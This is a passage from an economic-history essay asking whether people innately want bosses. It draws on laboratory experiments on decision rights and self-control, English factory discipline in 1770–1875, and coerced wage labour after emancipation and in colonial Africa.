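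In the second experiment, 40 male Harvard students built Lego figures for pay that started at $2.00 and fell by 11 cents with each figure. For half of the students, the finished figures accumulated on the desk. For the other half, the experimenter took each figure apart while the student built the next, then handed back the same pieces. The first group built 10.6 figures on average and the second 7.2. The median student stopped at $1.01 in the first group and $1.40 in the second, so students required about 40% more pay to keep building when they saw their work taken apart.

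The samples are small and the students unusual, but both experiments suggest that people will accept less pay for work that somebody notices or that leaves something behind. This is some support for a need to be useful. However, the sheets were of no obvious use to anyone even when the experimenter filed them, so the students were responding to something closer to recognition.

The first experiment gives mixed evidence on whether people want an employer. The students who worked for the lowest pay were the ones whose work somebody inspected, and inspecting work is part of what a boss does, so perhaps people like having someone check on them. But all three groups did the same task, and the inspected group's only extra instruction was to write their names on the sheets, so they got more attention but hardly any more direction. Ariely and colleagues also remark that ordering someone to toil for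 no reason is the best way to show who is boss. If people wanted direction for its own sake, they should have minded pointless orders less.

### The price of deciding for yourself

Economists have measured more directly how much people will pay to make their own decisions. Making a decision usually benefits people because they can pick what they like, so researchers have to subtract that benefit to find out whether people value deciding for its own sake.

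In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2013, published in *Econometrica* in 2014), Bartling, Fehr and Herz used a two-player game. The "principal" starts with the right to run a project and can keep it or hand it to an "agent". Whoever holds the right chooses between two versions of the project and decides how much effort to pay for. More effort makes success more likely, and the outcome affects both players' earnings. The principal must state the lowest effort from the agent for which she would hand over control. At that level, she should be indifferent between keeping control and giving it up.

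Each option amounts to a gamble. In the second part of the experiment, the researchers show the principal the same two gambles without mentioning the game, and find out what guaranteed sum she considers as good as each. If she values the gamble from keeping control at *K* and the gamble from delegating at *D*, she values control itself at *D* − *K*.

For example, suppose a principal who runs the project herself has a 50% chance of winning 200 points, a gamble she would swap for a certain 90. She will give up control only if the agent tries hard enough to give her a 65% chance of 180 points, which she would swap for a certain 105. She treats the two gambles as equally good during the game, even though she values the second 15 points more outside it, so she must be willing to lose 15 points to stay in charge.

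On average, principals valued the delegation gamble 16.7% more than the control gamble. Most of them put a positive value on control in all ten versions of the game, and that value rose with the amount at stake. The calculation accounts for principals' attitudes to risk and their guesses about the agent, which could otherwise explain a reluctance to delegate.

But a principal decides for the agent as well as for herself, so she may be paying for power over someone else, as Coase thought some shopkeepers did. Ferreira and colleagues (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, tried to separate the motives in France and Japan. Participants in both countries valued control. Self-reliance made a clear difference to how much they valued it, while the desires for power and for independence from other people did not.

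A simpler experiment removes the power altogether. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, recruited 1,422 people online from around the world. Each participant first made ten choices between pairs of lotteries, which the researchers used to find two lotteries that she liked equally. Either she or a stranger then picked which of the two she would play. The stranger earned the same whatever happened. Since the participant liked both lotteries equally, choosing could not get her one she preferred, so any money she paid to choose must have been for the choice itself.

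Of the participants, 53.8% would pay to choose, 27.1% would pay to have the stranger choose, and 19.1% would pay for neither. Those who wanted to choose would give up an average of 14% of the lottery's expected value, and those who wanted to delegate would give up 9%. Counting payments to delegate as negative, the average across the whole sample was 5% in favour of choosing. The pattern was similar among students in a laboratory and among participants whose earlier choices were consistent enough for the researchers to be confident that they really were indifferent.

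This experiment resembles Coase's test, but with a single decision in place of a job. Most people preferred to decide for themselves, as Coase would have expected, but more than a quarter accepted less money to have someone else decide. That minority is too large to dismiss, but neither the wish to be directed nor the wish to choose was common enough to count as innate in nearly everybody.

The people who delegated may have liked leaving things to chance rather than wanting a person in charge, since a stranger's pick between two equally good lotteries is much like chance. In another version, where the alternative to choosing was a coin toss, the average price people put on choosing stayed positive but fell by half. People evidently objected more to a stranger's decision than to a coin toss, which is hard to reconcile with Ferreira and colleagues' finding that independence from others is not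 an important motive.

### Autonomy as a basic need

Many psychologists would expect people to resist direction. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, who set out self-determination theory in 1985, regard autonomy, competence and relatedness (close ties with others) as basic needs that are innate and essential to well-being. If they are right, it would be odd for humans to have evolved a wish for an employer, unless employers left autonomy intact.

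In self-determination theory, autonomy means acting willingly rather than acting alone. A nurse who follows a doctor's instructions because she agrees with them is autonomous, while a freelancer who hates every commission but needs the money may not be. The theory therefore predicts that people are worse off with a controlling boss, not that they are better off without a boss.

A taste for autonomy seems to be widespread, with culture affecting how strong it is. The experiments therefore only partly support critics who have long objected that autonomy is a Western ideal and that people elsewhere care more about duty and belonging. In *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, Freundt and Herz used a similar measure with large samples of the general population in nine countries. They found that many people preferred to choose, but that countries differed starkly. These differences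 seemed to be related to how far people in a country accept unequal power, although nine countries are too few to be sure. In *Freedom counts* (2025), a survey of 4,902 people in ten countries, an overwhelming majority valued freedom for its own sake when they judged the options open to other people.

These experiments don't test the theory's main claim, which is about what people need to flourish, not what they will pay for. Supporters usually rely on questionnaires, in which people who feel free in what they do also tend to report that their lives are going well. But their lives going well may make them feel freer. Freundt and colleagues add that questionnaires can't separate a love of choosing from the practical advantages of having a choice. When they compared their own measure with several standard questionnaires, including one that Deci and Ryan developed, they found no relationship.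 The two methods apparently measure different things, so findings from one don't confirm findings from the other.

### What twin studies can show

If attitudes to bosses were partly innate, one might expect to find genes that influence them. Researchers have looked for this by comparing twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins are more alike in some respect, genes may be the reason. The simplest estimate of the share of variation due to genes, called heritability, is

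*h*² = 2(*r*ᵢ − *r*ᶠ)

where *r*ᵢ is the correlation between identical twins and *r*ᶠ the correlation between fraternal twins. If the correlations for being self-employed were 0.5 and 0.3, heritability would be 0.4. The calculation assumes that identical twins don't influence each other more than fraternal twins do, which is doubtful when one twin can bring the other into the business.

Studies of this kind generally find some heritability both for self-employment and for what people value in a job. These findings don't show that human nature includes an attitude to employers, because heritability measures differences between people, while an innate trait is one that nearly everyone shares. Having five fingers on each hand is clearly innate, yet its heritability is low because most people with fewer have lost them in accidents. If every human had an equally strong inborn wish for a boss,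 the heritability of that wish would be zero, because people would not differ in it.

Differences in self-employment could be heritable because genes affect people's willingness to take risks, rather than their feelings about bosses. In an economy where starting a business is risky, people with a greater appetite for risk would do it more often. In a society of small farmers, where nearly everyone is self-employed, the same genes would make no difference to who has an employer. Twin studies do suggest that some people are better suited to having a boss than others, which fits the wide spread in Freundt and colleagues' results.

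### Fifteen minutes and a working life

Everyone in these experiments, including the students who walked, waited or built Lego figures, had agreed to do as a researcher told them, usually for money. The experiments on effort and idleness therefore compare one directed activity with another, and none includes people who were free to do something of their own choosing.

Laboratory tasks are also much shorter than jobs, and people's feelings about work could change in either direction over time. Inzlicht and colleagues report that people become less willing to make an effort the more they have already made, so a task that is pleasant for 15 minutes may be miserable for 15 years. But people can also learn to like effort that is regularly rewarded, and may grow attached to a job they disliked at first. Short experiments may also miss people's need for help to keep working. Nobody needs it for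 15 minutes, but many people do over months, and a few workers even choose contracts that penalise them for slacking. Studies that give people work for weeks, as researchers did in a Rohingya refugee camp, come closest to solving these problems.

The decisions were also small. Letting a stranger pick between two lotteries is very different from employment, in which a worker agrees to follow orders before knowing what they will be. Bartling and colleagues found that people valued control more when more was at stake, so they might value control over a whole career highly. Bartling and colleagues also cite research in which entrepreneurs and scientists accepted lower earnings in exchange for autonomy. Those choices lasted for years and affected people's livelihoods, but the research did not hold everything else constant. As Freundt and colleagues point out, an unexplained gap in pay may reflect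 something the researchers failed to measure.

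## English workers and the factory, 1770 to 1875

From the 1770s, English people who had always set their own working hours could take jobs in mechanised factories, where somebody else set them. Factories differed from homes in many ways besides who directed the work, so this was far from a controlled experiment. But people were deciding how to spend years of their lives rather than who should pick a lottery. Records of what factory owners paid also survive, which allows a rough version of Coase's test.

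### Work by the piece

Before the factories, most English manufacturing workers made goods at home or in workshops. A weaver would get yarn from a merchant, return the finished cloth on Saturday, and collect a fixed sum for each piece. In Coase's terms, she was closer to a contractor than a servant.

The economic historian Gregory Clark argued in *Factory Discipline* (1994) that such workers largely controlled their own pace, hours and conduct. According to his 1999 chapter for UC Davis students, also titled *Factory Discipline*, many rested after collecting their pay until Monday, Tuesday or even Wednesday, then worked very long hours on Thursday and Friday, sometimes through the night. People called the custom of taking Monday off "Saint Monday". Workers also stopped for a wedding or a hanging and made up the time later.

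Workers who could not afford a machine rented one, often along with space in a workshop. A frame for knitting stockings cost 120 shillings and rented for one shilling a week. The owner therefore got back 43% of its price each year however little the knitter produced, and had no reason to hurry him. In the 1840s more than 30,000 knitters probably worked in such shops, which often opened for 14 to 17 hours a day and let them come and go. Owners said they wanted more control but had to offer this freedom to attract workers. Even so, one knitter usually worked from six in the morning until the shop closed at ten at night because, he said, he had "no money to go to a public house with".

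Clark used lists of knitters' weekly output in official reports to measure how irregular this work was. The table shows the week-to-week variation as a percentage of the average.

| Knitters | Weeks recorded | Variation for individual workers | Variation for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 at home, 1845 | 16 | 53.7% | 6.8% |
| 54 in a workshop, 1845 | 15 | 37.8% | 8.0% |
| 38 in a workshop, 1854 | 14 | 24.4% | 4.9% |
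| 10 in a workshop, 1854 | 7 | 12.6% | 6.7% |
| 20 in a workshop, 1854 | 8 | 9.4% | 2.8% |

If changes in demand had caused the irregularity, everyone would have produced less in the same weeks, and the group's output would have varied a lot too. When people vary independently, their ups and downs mostly cancel out, so the total for *n* similar workers should vary by about *v*/√*n*, where *v* is one worker's variation. For the 120 knitters at home, that is 53.7/√120, or about 5%, not far below the actual 6.8%.

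So most of the variation came from the workers' own lives, although the lists don't record whether a knitter who produced little was resting, ill or busy with a harvest. In the steadiest workshop, though, individual output varied by less than 10%, so some knitters evidently kept regular habits without anyone making them.

### Inside the factory

Factory owners set the hours and controlled what people did during them. They fined workers, locked them out for the day or dismissed them for arriving a few minutes late, talking, eating or whistling. One cotton mill's list of offences from 1805 to 1813 includes dancing, "Riding on each other's back" and "Terrifying S. Pearson with her ugly face".

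Owners imposed such rules even on people they paid by the piece, who already lost money when they slacked. In Belfast in the 1890s, 21 of 32 linen mills locked out pieceworkers who were a few minutes late, and 29 fined them. Yet time at work was a poor guide to output. In one weaving shed in 1923, 13 experienced weavers worked the same hours on the same kind of cloth. The best weaver got 93% of the possible output from her looms, and the worst got 70%. The best could have started two and a half hours later every day and still produced as much as the worst.

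Early factories had trouble finding and keeping workers. The historian Sidney Pollard reports in his 1963 article *Factory Discipline in the Industrial Revolution* that many factories resembled workhouses and prisons, as working people well knew. One stocking manufacturer gave up trying to introduce regular hours because his men hated them and were jeered at by other workers. The cotton firm McConnel and Kennedy assumed that spinners who were more than two or three hours late on a Monday had left for good. It replaced about 20 workers a week, or roughly its whole workforce every year. A flax mill on the edge of Leeds had lower turnover, about 20% a year. Some of the workers who left these firms presumably went to other factories.

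Much of Pollard's evidence comes from employers and their admirers, who had reasons to portray workers as lazy. Employers are more believable when they describe their own methods. Around 40 to 45% of cotton workers were under 18, and in 1833 a government commission asked mill owners how they made children obey. Pollard counted 575 answers in which owners cited a punishment or deterrent, most often dismissal, and 34 in which they cited kindness or a reward. A manager at a Scottish mill recalled that the first children there were "very much beat at first before they could be taught their business".

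If children were born wanting to work for an employer, they should have needed less of this. But few children would happily work twelve hours a day in a mill, whoever was in charge, so their resistance is only modest evidence against an innate drive to work for employers.

### What the pay premium measures

Clark compared the pay of people who used the same techniques inside and outside factories in the early nineteenth century. A pieceworker's weekly output is

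*h* = *w*/θ

where *w* is the weekly wage and θ is the pay for each unit. Factory workers earned about 1.6 times as much a week as independent workers and about 1.17 times as much per unit. They therefore produced 1.6/1.17, or nearly 1.4 times as much.

Suppose a weaver earned 10 shillings a week at home and could earn 16 in a factory. Most of the extra six shillings paid for extra cloth, since she would have earned about 13.7 shillings if she had woven as much at home. The remaining 2.3 shillings are the pay premium, so the value she set on direction, *s* − *w*, appears to be 13.7 − 16, or minus 2.3 shillings.

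Competition between employers makes the premium a better measure of what workers required to accept worse conditions. In 1838 a cotton worker in Manchester lived within walking distance of at least 100 mills, so an owner who offered worse conditions than his rivals would have had to offer higher wages. The premium can't reflect the tastes of a few unusually independent people, because the mills in the parish of Manchester alone employed 39,000 workers.

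The extra pay in factories may not all have been compensation for taking orders. Factories demanded 60 to 70 hours a week, while Clark estimates that people keeping hand workers' traditional hours would have worked 45 to 53. Someone who chooses to stop after 50 hours will probably want more than the usual rate for the next ten, whoever directs the work. Steam-powered mills were also noisy and dusty. And if home workers were slow to leave a declining trade, the gap in pay would exaggerate how much they disliked factories.

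Two other findings make it more likely that discipline was at least part of the problem. Workshops paid no more per unit than home work, so workers apparently didn't mind leaving home or working in a crowd. In an early twentieth-century British experiment, eight pieceworkers had to keep silent on alternate days. They produced 7.6% more on the silent days, and so earned more, but greatly disliked them. The experiment shows that they disliked this rule, but not that they disliked having a boss.

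### Why discipline won

Discipline had become the norm in textile factories by the middle of the nineteenth century. This is puzzling if workers disliked discipline and owners had to pay extra for it, because mills that left their workers free should then have been able to undercut the others. Scholars have disagreed about whether discipline spread because it was efficient or because it let owners exploit workers, and about whether it came from new technology or from a new way of organising people.

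Clark chooses one writer to represent each combination. David Landes thought powered machinery made the factory the efficient way to work. Oliver Williamson also thought factories were efficient, but because of their organisation. Karl Marx argued that owners used machinery to exploit workers. Stephen Marglin agreed that owners exploited workers, but thought they did so by taking control of how people worked, with or without better machines.

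Clark rejects exploitation as an explanation because mills competed for workers and paid them more. He also rejects the most familiar efficiency explanation, that machines and the division of labour forced everyone to work at the same time. The cotton manufacturer Ashworth said that a labourer who puts down his spade idles eighteen pence of capital, while a worker who leaves the mill idles £100,000.

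To test this argument, Clark imagined a weaving mill that opened for 13.2 hours a day instead of 11. Each worker would have to produce the same weekly output as in an ordinary mill, but could take a day off or start up to 2.2 hours late every morning. The owner would have to pay for more coal and supervision, and keep enough half-finished goods in stock that no worker had to wait for another. Clark put the total cost at about 3% of the wage bill, far less than the 17% premium owners paid for discipline.

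The history of the potteries supports the same conclusion. A single item could be handled by 29 workers, so coordination should have mattered at least as much as in weaving, but most potters kept their old freedoms into the twentieth century. Josiah Wedgwood, who did insist on fixed hours, complained in 1776 that his men had spent four days of the week at a local festival.

Clark thinks the important difference was the cost of machinery. Potters worked mostly by hand, while a weaving mill was full of expensive looms. An owner who got a third more cloth from each loom spread the loom's cost over more output and could afford to pay up to 25% more for each unit.

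This explains why owners wanted more work, but not why they needed rules to get it. They could have charged a high rent for each loom, paid a higher rate for the cloth and let workers decide how long to stay. A weaver who wanted a factory income could then have earned it without being fined for talking. Sheffield cutlery grinders worked under such an arrangement until at least the 1890s, and some hairdressers still rent their chairs.

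Clark concluded that workers lacked the self-control to do this and "effectively hired capitalists to make them work harder". If a weaver starts five minutes late, she will hardly notice the difference in her pay on Saturday. The same is true of the next five minutes, so she can waste a whole morning without ever making a decision that seems costly. A lock-out makes the first five minutes expensive. In Clark's model she prefers the factory if

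*U*(*w*₁, *e*₁) − *d* > *U*(*w*₀, *e*₀)

where *U* is her satisfaction with a given wage and amount of effort, *w*₁ and *e*₁ are her wage and effort in the factory, *w*₀ and *e*₀ are what she manages by herself, and *d* is the unpleasantness of discipline. So even in this theory, workers dislike direction and accept it because it makes them richer.

Clark himself said that his explanation of why workers needed outside discipline was speculation. One rival explanation is that factory pay was partly insurance, as Knight would have expected. A weaver who rented an expensive loom would still owe the rent when she was ill. An owner who charged no rent took on that risk, and then needed rules to stop people from slacking at his expense. But *Self-control and the Development of Work Arrangements*, by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, points out that such discipline should not make people work harder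 than they would for themselves, whereas Clark found that factory workers produced a third more.

### A test in Mysore

The same three economists tested the idea on living workers. Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015), in *Self-Control at Work*, ran a data-entry office in Mysore, India, for 13 months. The main experiment covered 102 workers, who typed information from scanned images and earned 0.03 rupees for each correct entry, plus a small sum for turning up. On some days they could set themselves a target. A worker who made *y* correct entries with a target of *X* then earned

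*by* if *y* ≥ *X*, and ½*by* if *y* < *X*

where *b* is the normal rate. A target could never increase her pay for a given amount of work, and missing it halved her piece earnings for the day. Anyone who could rely on herself to work as hard as she intended should therefore have set the target at zero.

Workers who had the choice set a positive target 36% of the time. Offering the choice raised output by 2% on average, which implies an increase of about 6% when workers set a target. The researchers estimate that the piece rate would have had to rise by 18% to have the same effect.

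Like the English weavers, the typists worked harder as payday approached, and produced 8% more at the end of the pay week than at the beginning. Those whose output rose more than average on paydays were 49% more likely to set targets, as one would expect if weak self-control caused both patterns. Confusion is an unlikely explanation, because workers scored 93% on average in a quiz about the contracts. In a survey at the end, 73% agreed that rules against absence would be good because the rules would help them come to work more often.

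This is good evidence that some people want help to work harder, but weaker evidence that they want a boss. Workers turned down the penalty most of the time, and 16% never chose it. Those who did choose it set its strictness themselves. When the researchers imposed targets instead, the higher ones raised output, but no target clearly raised earnings, because workers often missed them and lost half their piece pay. So even people who know they need pressure to work have reason to want control over how much they face.

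Working near other people can provide some of the same help. In pilot data, Kaur and colleagues found that when workers sat near someone with above-average output, they produced 5% more and were 5 percentage points less likely to choose a penalty. A freelancer might get the same benefit from a shared office. The typists and weavers wanted to work harder to earn more, so these findings don't show that people would want such pressure if they had no use for the money.

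### Clock time and longer hours

In his 1967 essay *Time, Work-Discipline, and Industrial Capitalism*, the historian E. P. Thompson argued that the factory changed people's attitudes as well as their hours. People had once worked according to the task at hand, he wrote, such as bringing in a harvest before the rain. Employers, schools and preachers then taught them to work by the clock and to think of idle time as wasted. On his account, early factory workers fought the new discipline, while their grandchildren accepted it and bargained over overtime.

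Pollard's examples of this teaching include Sunday schools, which employers supported partly to instil obedience, and fines for workers who swore. One cotton firm employed a man to stop children from loitering in the streets on Sundays. Pollard thought that formerly independent workers took at least another generation to adapt. If so, people today may feel that a regular job is natural because their society has taught them to. That would explain the norm to work without assuming an innate wish for an employer.

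Critics of Thompson, including the geographers Paul Glennie and Nigel Thrift, replied that clock time was part of everyday life in England long before the factories. Farm records also suggest that steady work was older than he implied. Clark (2001), in *The Industrious Revolution?*, found that four regular workers on a Bedfordshire estate worked an average of 291.5 days each in 1647–8. On a Northamptonshire estate, five men worked between 264 and 300 days in 1727–8. The amount of wheat a man threshed in a day did not rise between 1267 and 1850, and may have fallen. Regular estate workers may have been steadier than most, but their records show that some English people worked all year for an employer well before the factories.

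Hours probably rose in some trades. Clark found that textile workers' effective hours increased by as much as 30% when they moved into factories. He also cites Hans-Joachim Voth's evidence from criminal court records that Londoners worked considerably longer by the end of the eighteenth century. Discipline may not have been the only reason. Jan de Vries suggested that families were already working more in the seventeenth century to buy new goods such as books, mirrors and earthenware. Clark's records of sawing and threshing show no sign of harder daily work in that period, though families could have worked on more days or sent more members out to earn.

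### Prison for leaving a job

Until 1875, a British worker who broke an employment contract committed a crime under Master and Servant law, the branch of law from which Coase took his definition of employment. Magistrates could imprison workers who left before their contracts ended. The historian Christopher Frank describes a long campaign against these penalties by trade unions, a few radical solicitors and the Chartists, a working-class movement that demanded the vote.

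Naidu and Yuchtman (2013), in *Coercive Contract Enforcement*, found that prosecutions increased when textile, iron and coal prices rose and those industries needed more workers. The likely reason is that workers could then earn more elsewhere, and employers used the threat of prison to keep them. After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties, wages rose more in counties that had seen more prosecutions.

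The link between good times and prosecutions is plausible but not secure. *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"* (Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the original results, but they held up in only half of the additional checks. The results were sensitive, for example, to comparing these prosecutions with those for other offences.

Employers would have had little need to threaten workers with prison if workers had been eager to stay. Long service in this period is therefore poor evidence of contentment. The threat of prison also makes factory wages harder to interpret, because if it kept wages down, a fully free workforce might have demanded an even larger premium.

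But the prosecutions don't show that people disliked employment as such. A man who left an ironworks during a boom was probably going to an employer who paid better. The law also punished people for leaving jobs they had agreed to take, and may have wanted at the time, whereas colonial governments elsewhere pressured people to take jobs in the first place.

Most adults who entered the mills were not legally obliged to, and a weekly wage 60% higher attracted poor families. Some people had less choice, such as handloom weavers, whose earnings fell as power looms spread, and children, who went where their parents or the parish sent them. Still, many people evidently preferred working under a boss for more money to working without one for less. That choice alone doesn't show whether they wanted a boss or only tolerated one.

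Trades in which workers could earn a living without factory discipline are more informative. Coal miners and potters kept their own hours long after textile workers had lost theirs. In 1907 a Scottish pit owner said that a miner took "an idle day whenever he wishes", and in 1931 a potter reported still having no set time for starting or stopping work.

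## Recruiting wage workers after slavery and in colonial Africa

English miners and potters could refuse factory discipline because they had another way to earn a living. Freed slaves in the Americas and farmers in colonial Africa often had or hoped for one too, growing crops on their own land. Planters, settlers and mining companies wanted them to work for wages instead. If people innately wanted to work for employers, this recruitment should have been fairly easy.

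### The American South after 1865

About four million formerly enslaved people in the southern United States were free by the end of 1865. Many planters hoped to pay them wages but keep the working methods of slavery, with large gangs in the cotton fields under an overseer. Freed people mostly wanted land. The W. W. Norton textbook chapter *The Meaning of Freedom* quotes Merrimon Howard, a freedman from Mississippi, who wrote that only land would let the poor "enjoy the sweet boon of freedom". On one Tennessee plantation, former slaves claimed to be "joint heirs" to the estate.

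Few freed people got land. The planters kept it but needed people to farm it, and many freed people resisted gang labour. The usual compromise in cotton was sharecropping, in which a family worked its own plot and gave the landlord a share of the crop, often half. In Knight's terms, the family gave up the insurance that a wage provides, because a bad harvest now cost it money. In return, it had no overseer watching it all day.

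These workers had other reasons to prefer a share of the crop, so they may not have been giving up money for independence alone. Planters were short of cash and some cheated their workers, so cotton in the field may have seemed safer than a promise of wages. Many of the workers had also worked in gangs as slaves, so their refusal to return to gang labor is weak evidence of how they would have felt about working for an employer who had never owned slaves.

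They also worked less. Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch, in *One Kind of Freedom* (1977), estimated that the rural Black population supplied 28 to 37% fewer hours of labour per head than it had under slavery. Nobody had recorded the total, so they built it up from its parts:

*L* = Σ *n* × *p* × *d* × *h* × *e*

For each group (men, women and children), *n* is its share of the population, *p* the proportion who worked, *d* their days of work per year and *h* their hours per day. The weight *e* converts an hour of a woman's or child's work into the equivalent amount of a man's work. Because these factors are multiplied, a 10% fall in each of *p*, *d* and *h* would reduce the total by 27%.

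In the estimate, a woman who left the cotton field to cook and look after her children would count as working less, although Bhui and colleagues would have recorded her as working. Planters had also used the whip to get the earlier hours, so the estimate shows, unsurprisingly, that people would not freely work as much as slaves. Because it includes sharecroppers, it can't separate a dislike of long hours from a dislike of employers.

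Southern legislatures responded with the "Black Codes" of 1865 and 1866. Mississippi required Black people to have written proof of employment each January. Workers who left before their contracts ended forfeited the year's wages, and officers could arrest them and bring them back. If a convicted vagrant couldn't pay the fine, the sheriff could hire him out to someone who would. The codes didn't last, but southern states later passed other vagrancy and contract laws, including "enticement" laws that punished employers for hiring away each other's workers.

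Like the English prosecutions for breach of contract, these laws would have been pointless if workers had been eager to stay. But employers would have needed enticement laws only if workers were willing to leave for a better-paying employer, so at least some freed people were willing to work for wages on the right terms.

### Caribbean colonies with and without spare land

Slavery ended in Britain's Caribbean colonies in 1838, and freed people's chances of getting land varied widely from colony to colony. *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages* (Dippel, Greif and Trefler, 2015) compares 14 sugar colonies from that year until 1913. In Barbados and Antigua, planters owned and farmed almost all the land. Jamaica had mountain plots and abandoned estates, and Trinidad and Guyana had a large unfarmed hinterland.

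In many colonies, half or more of the former slaves had left the plantations by early autumn. Many came back by spring because they could find no other work, but where land was available, people kept leaving. The number of small freehold farms in Jamaica rose from 2,114 in 1838 to 19,397 in 1845 and 111,957 in 1890, and thousands of other people squatted. The drift away from the estates was weakest in Antigua, St Kitts and Barbados, according to the UCLA Anderson Review, and it seems that people there stayed because they had nowhere else to go.

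Plantation work was also exceptionally unpleasant. Planters expected about 90 hours a week at harvest, which came just when workers needed to bring in their own crops. To explain how planters kept labour cheap anyway, Dippel and colleagues use a bargaining model. In simplified form, the wage is

*w* = (1 − θ)*y* + θ*a*

where *y* is the value of what the worker produces on the plantation, *a* is what he could earn elsewhere, and θ, between 0 and 1, is the planter's bargaining power. Suppose *y* is 20 pence a day, *a* is 12 and θ is one half. The wage is then 16 pence. If the planter can keep the worker off good land, so that *a* falls to 4, the wage falls to 12.

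Planters had several ways to lower *a*. They evicted workers who left in mid-season and destroyed the crops around their cottages. In Trinidad the Crown owned 83% of the land and kept it off the market until large numbers of indentured workers had arrived from India. Local magistrates, many of them former overseers, treated setting foot on an abandoned estate as theft. Wages rose sharply after emancipation but had fallen back to their initial level by 1848.

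Planters' power then declined in some colonies more than in others. The price of sugar fell by three-quarters between 1838 and 1913, and islands with poor sugar land or bad luck stopped growing the crop. Hurricanes wrecked the plantations of the Virgin Islands, where former slaves took to raising livestock on small plots. Within 20 years, wages there had risen about 2.7-fold relative to those in Barbados. Dippel and colleagues estimate that wages rose by 20% and imprisonment fell by 53% where sugar collapsed entirely, while wages fell by 24% where sugar stayed dominant. Soil and storms largely determined where sugar survived, so this is fairly good evidence that coercion had held wages down.

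It is weaker evidence of how people feel about employers. The workers in the model care only about income, and they too would leave a plantation if they could make a better living on a farm. Still, if most freed people had wanted to work for an employer for its own sake, many would have stayed on the estates for less than they could earn by themselves. Planters evidently didn't expect this, since they went to so much trouble to close off the alternatives.

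### How a tax could make farmers take jobs

In British colonies in Africa, employers often wanted the labour of people who already had farms. A Kikuyu family in central Kenya, for example, grew its own food and needed little money. The colonial government created a need for money by imposing taxes. From 1903 it could charge up to three rupees a year for each hut, which taxed men with several wives more heavily, since each wife usually had her own hut. In 1910 it added a poll tax on every male aged 16 or over, which also covered unmarried sons. Until that year people could also pay in produce or labour, but afterwards they needed cash.

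A farmer could raise the cash by selling crops or animals, but that became harder as the government gave good land to European settlers. Otherwise he had to earn a wage. If he did neither, officials might seize his livestock.

Tarus (2005), in *Taxation, Migration and the Creation of a Working Class in Kenya*, gives figures that allow a rough calculation. Kikuyu workers on the coast earned six rupees a month with food in about 1907. Under a law of 1906, an employer marked a worker's ticket at the end of each day and paid him only after 30 working days. The number of days a man had to work for his tax was therefore

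*d* = 30*T*/*m*

where *T* is the tax and *m* the monthly wage. With one hut he owed 30 × 3/6, or 15 days, and with three huts 45. In practice even the man with one hut had to complete all 30 days before he saw any money, and some employers dismissed workers just before the ticket was full. One settler told a government commission in 1912–13 that the poll tax should be 15 or 20 rupees. At the same wage, that would have meant 75 or 100 days of work a year.

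Some supporters of such taxes were open about their purpose. A statement in the *East African Standard* of 8 February 1913 called taxation "the only possible method of compelling the native to leave his reserve" to look for work. Leys (1924), a doctor who had worked in Kenya, attributes it in his critical account *Kenya* to a speech by the governor, Percy Girouard, while Tarus attributes it to Girouard's successor, Henry Belfield. The statement includes the phrase "as we have previously pointed out", which would also suit a newspaper editorial, so it is safer to treat it as evidence of colonial opinion than of a particular governor's views.

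Cecil Rhodes was prime minister of the Cape Colony and also in charge of what the government called native affairs. In July 1894, in *The Glen Grey Speech*, he told the Cape parliament that young African men lived at home in idleness and needed a "gentle stimulus". If they faced a labour tax of ten shillings, he said, "they would have to work". Men who went out to work would not pay it. An MP's question in Hansard (1908) described the exemption as covering anyone with a certificate for six or nine months' work. The tax was more direct than a hut tax because it charged people for not having an employer. In Coase's terms, it lowered a man's reservation wage by ten shillings without making the job any better.

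Employers believed that such taxes worked. Hansard's *House of Assembly* (1925) records a member of the South African parliament opposing a tax cut on the grounds that the tax was "the only lever to get them to work" on Transvaal farms.

But taxes weren't the only reason Africans took wage work. The Kikuyu on the coast usually stayed for six to eight months and would have earned 36 to 48 rupees, enough to pay the tax on a dozen huts or more. African witnesses told the Kenyan commission that they had also gone to work to buy livestock or to marry. One of them, Gatoro wa Mureithi, had wanted money for a wife and for his own and his mother's tax, but his employer went away and never paid him.

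### Were Africans "target workers"?

According to the 1913 statement, higher wages would reduce the supply of labour because fewer men would have to go out to earn a family's tax. If the monthly wage doubled from 6 rupees to 12, a man could earn the tax on one hut in seven and a half days instead of 15.

Many employers said that African workers came to earn the price of something they wanted, such as a blanket or a cow, and went home once they had it. They called such a man a "target worker" and concluded that paying him more would only send him home sooner.

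Economists describe this behaviour with a backward-bending supply curve. When the wage rises, a worker loses more pay for each day off, which is a reason to work longer, but he is also richer and can afford more time off. The first effect is usually stronger at low wages. If the second is stronger at higher wages, hours worked fall as pay rises, and the curve bends back. The target worker is the extreme case, in which only the second effect operates.

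People outside Africa also work less when they can afford to, which is largely why people in rich countries work far fewer hours than their great-great-grandparents did. Leaving a job after earning a target sum would also be odd evidence of wanting an employer, since someone who enjoyed having a boss would have a reason to stay after earning enough for a cow. If a worker leaves once he has earned enough to pay a tax, that shows only that he came because of the tax.

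The claim also fails to separate one man's behaviour from a whole workforce's. Berg (1961), in *Backward-Sloping Labor Supply Functions in Dual Economies*, analysed separately how much labour an individual offers, how much the whole wage economy receives and how much one territory receives. Suppose 100 men each work six months a year, supplying 600 months of labour. If the wage rises by half, each man meets his target in four months. If the better pay also attracts another 100 men with the same target, the labour supply rises to 800 months, even though every man is a target worker.

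The best evidence on what happened when pay rose comes from the Copperbelt, a mining region on both sides of the border between the Belgian Congo and British Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia. *From coercion to compensation* (Juif and Frankema, 2016) describes how the Belgian company Union Minière recruited workers in its early years. Recruiters went from village to village with soldiers or mine police and gave each chief a quota, usually asking for twice as many men as they needed because half would desert. In the mines, between 70 and 140 of every 1,000 workers died each year from 1913 to 1917. Forced recruitment and the risk of death are enough to explain the desertions, without a theory of African attitudes to work.

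In 1925 Northern Rhodesia, which was about to open large mines of its own, limited how many workers Union Minière could recruit there. Wages soon rose. A full year's pay would have bought a family one or two times the bare necessities in the early 1920s, about three times in the 1930s, and seven or eight times by the late 1950s. In the Congo, the company also built clinics and schools and encouraged workers to bring their families.

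| Years | Workers who came without being recruited | Desertions, as a share of the workforce | Women per 100 men in the compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920–25 | 25.6% | 7.7% | 28 |
| 1926–30 | 45.2% | about 5% | 37 |
| 1931–40 | 77.9% | about 4% | 55 |
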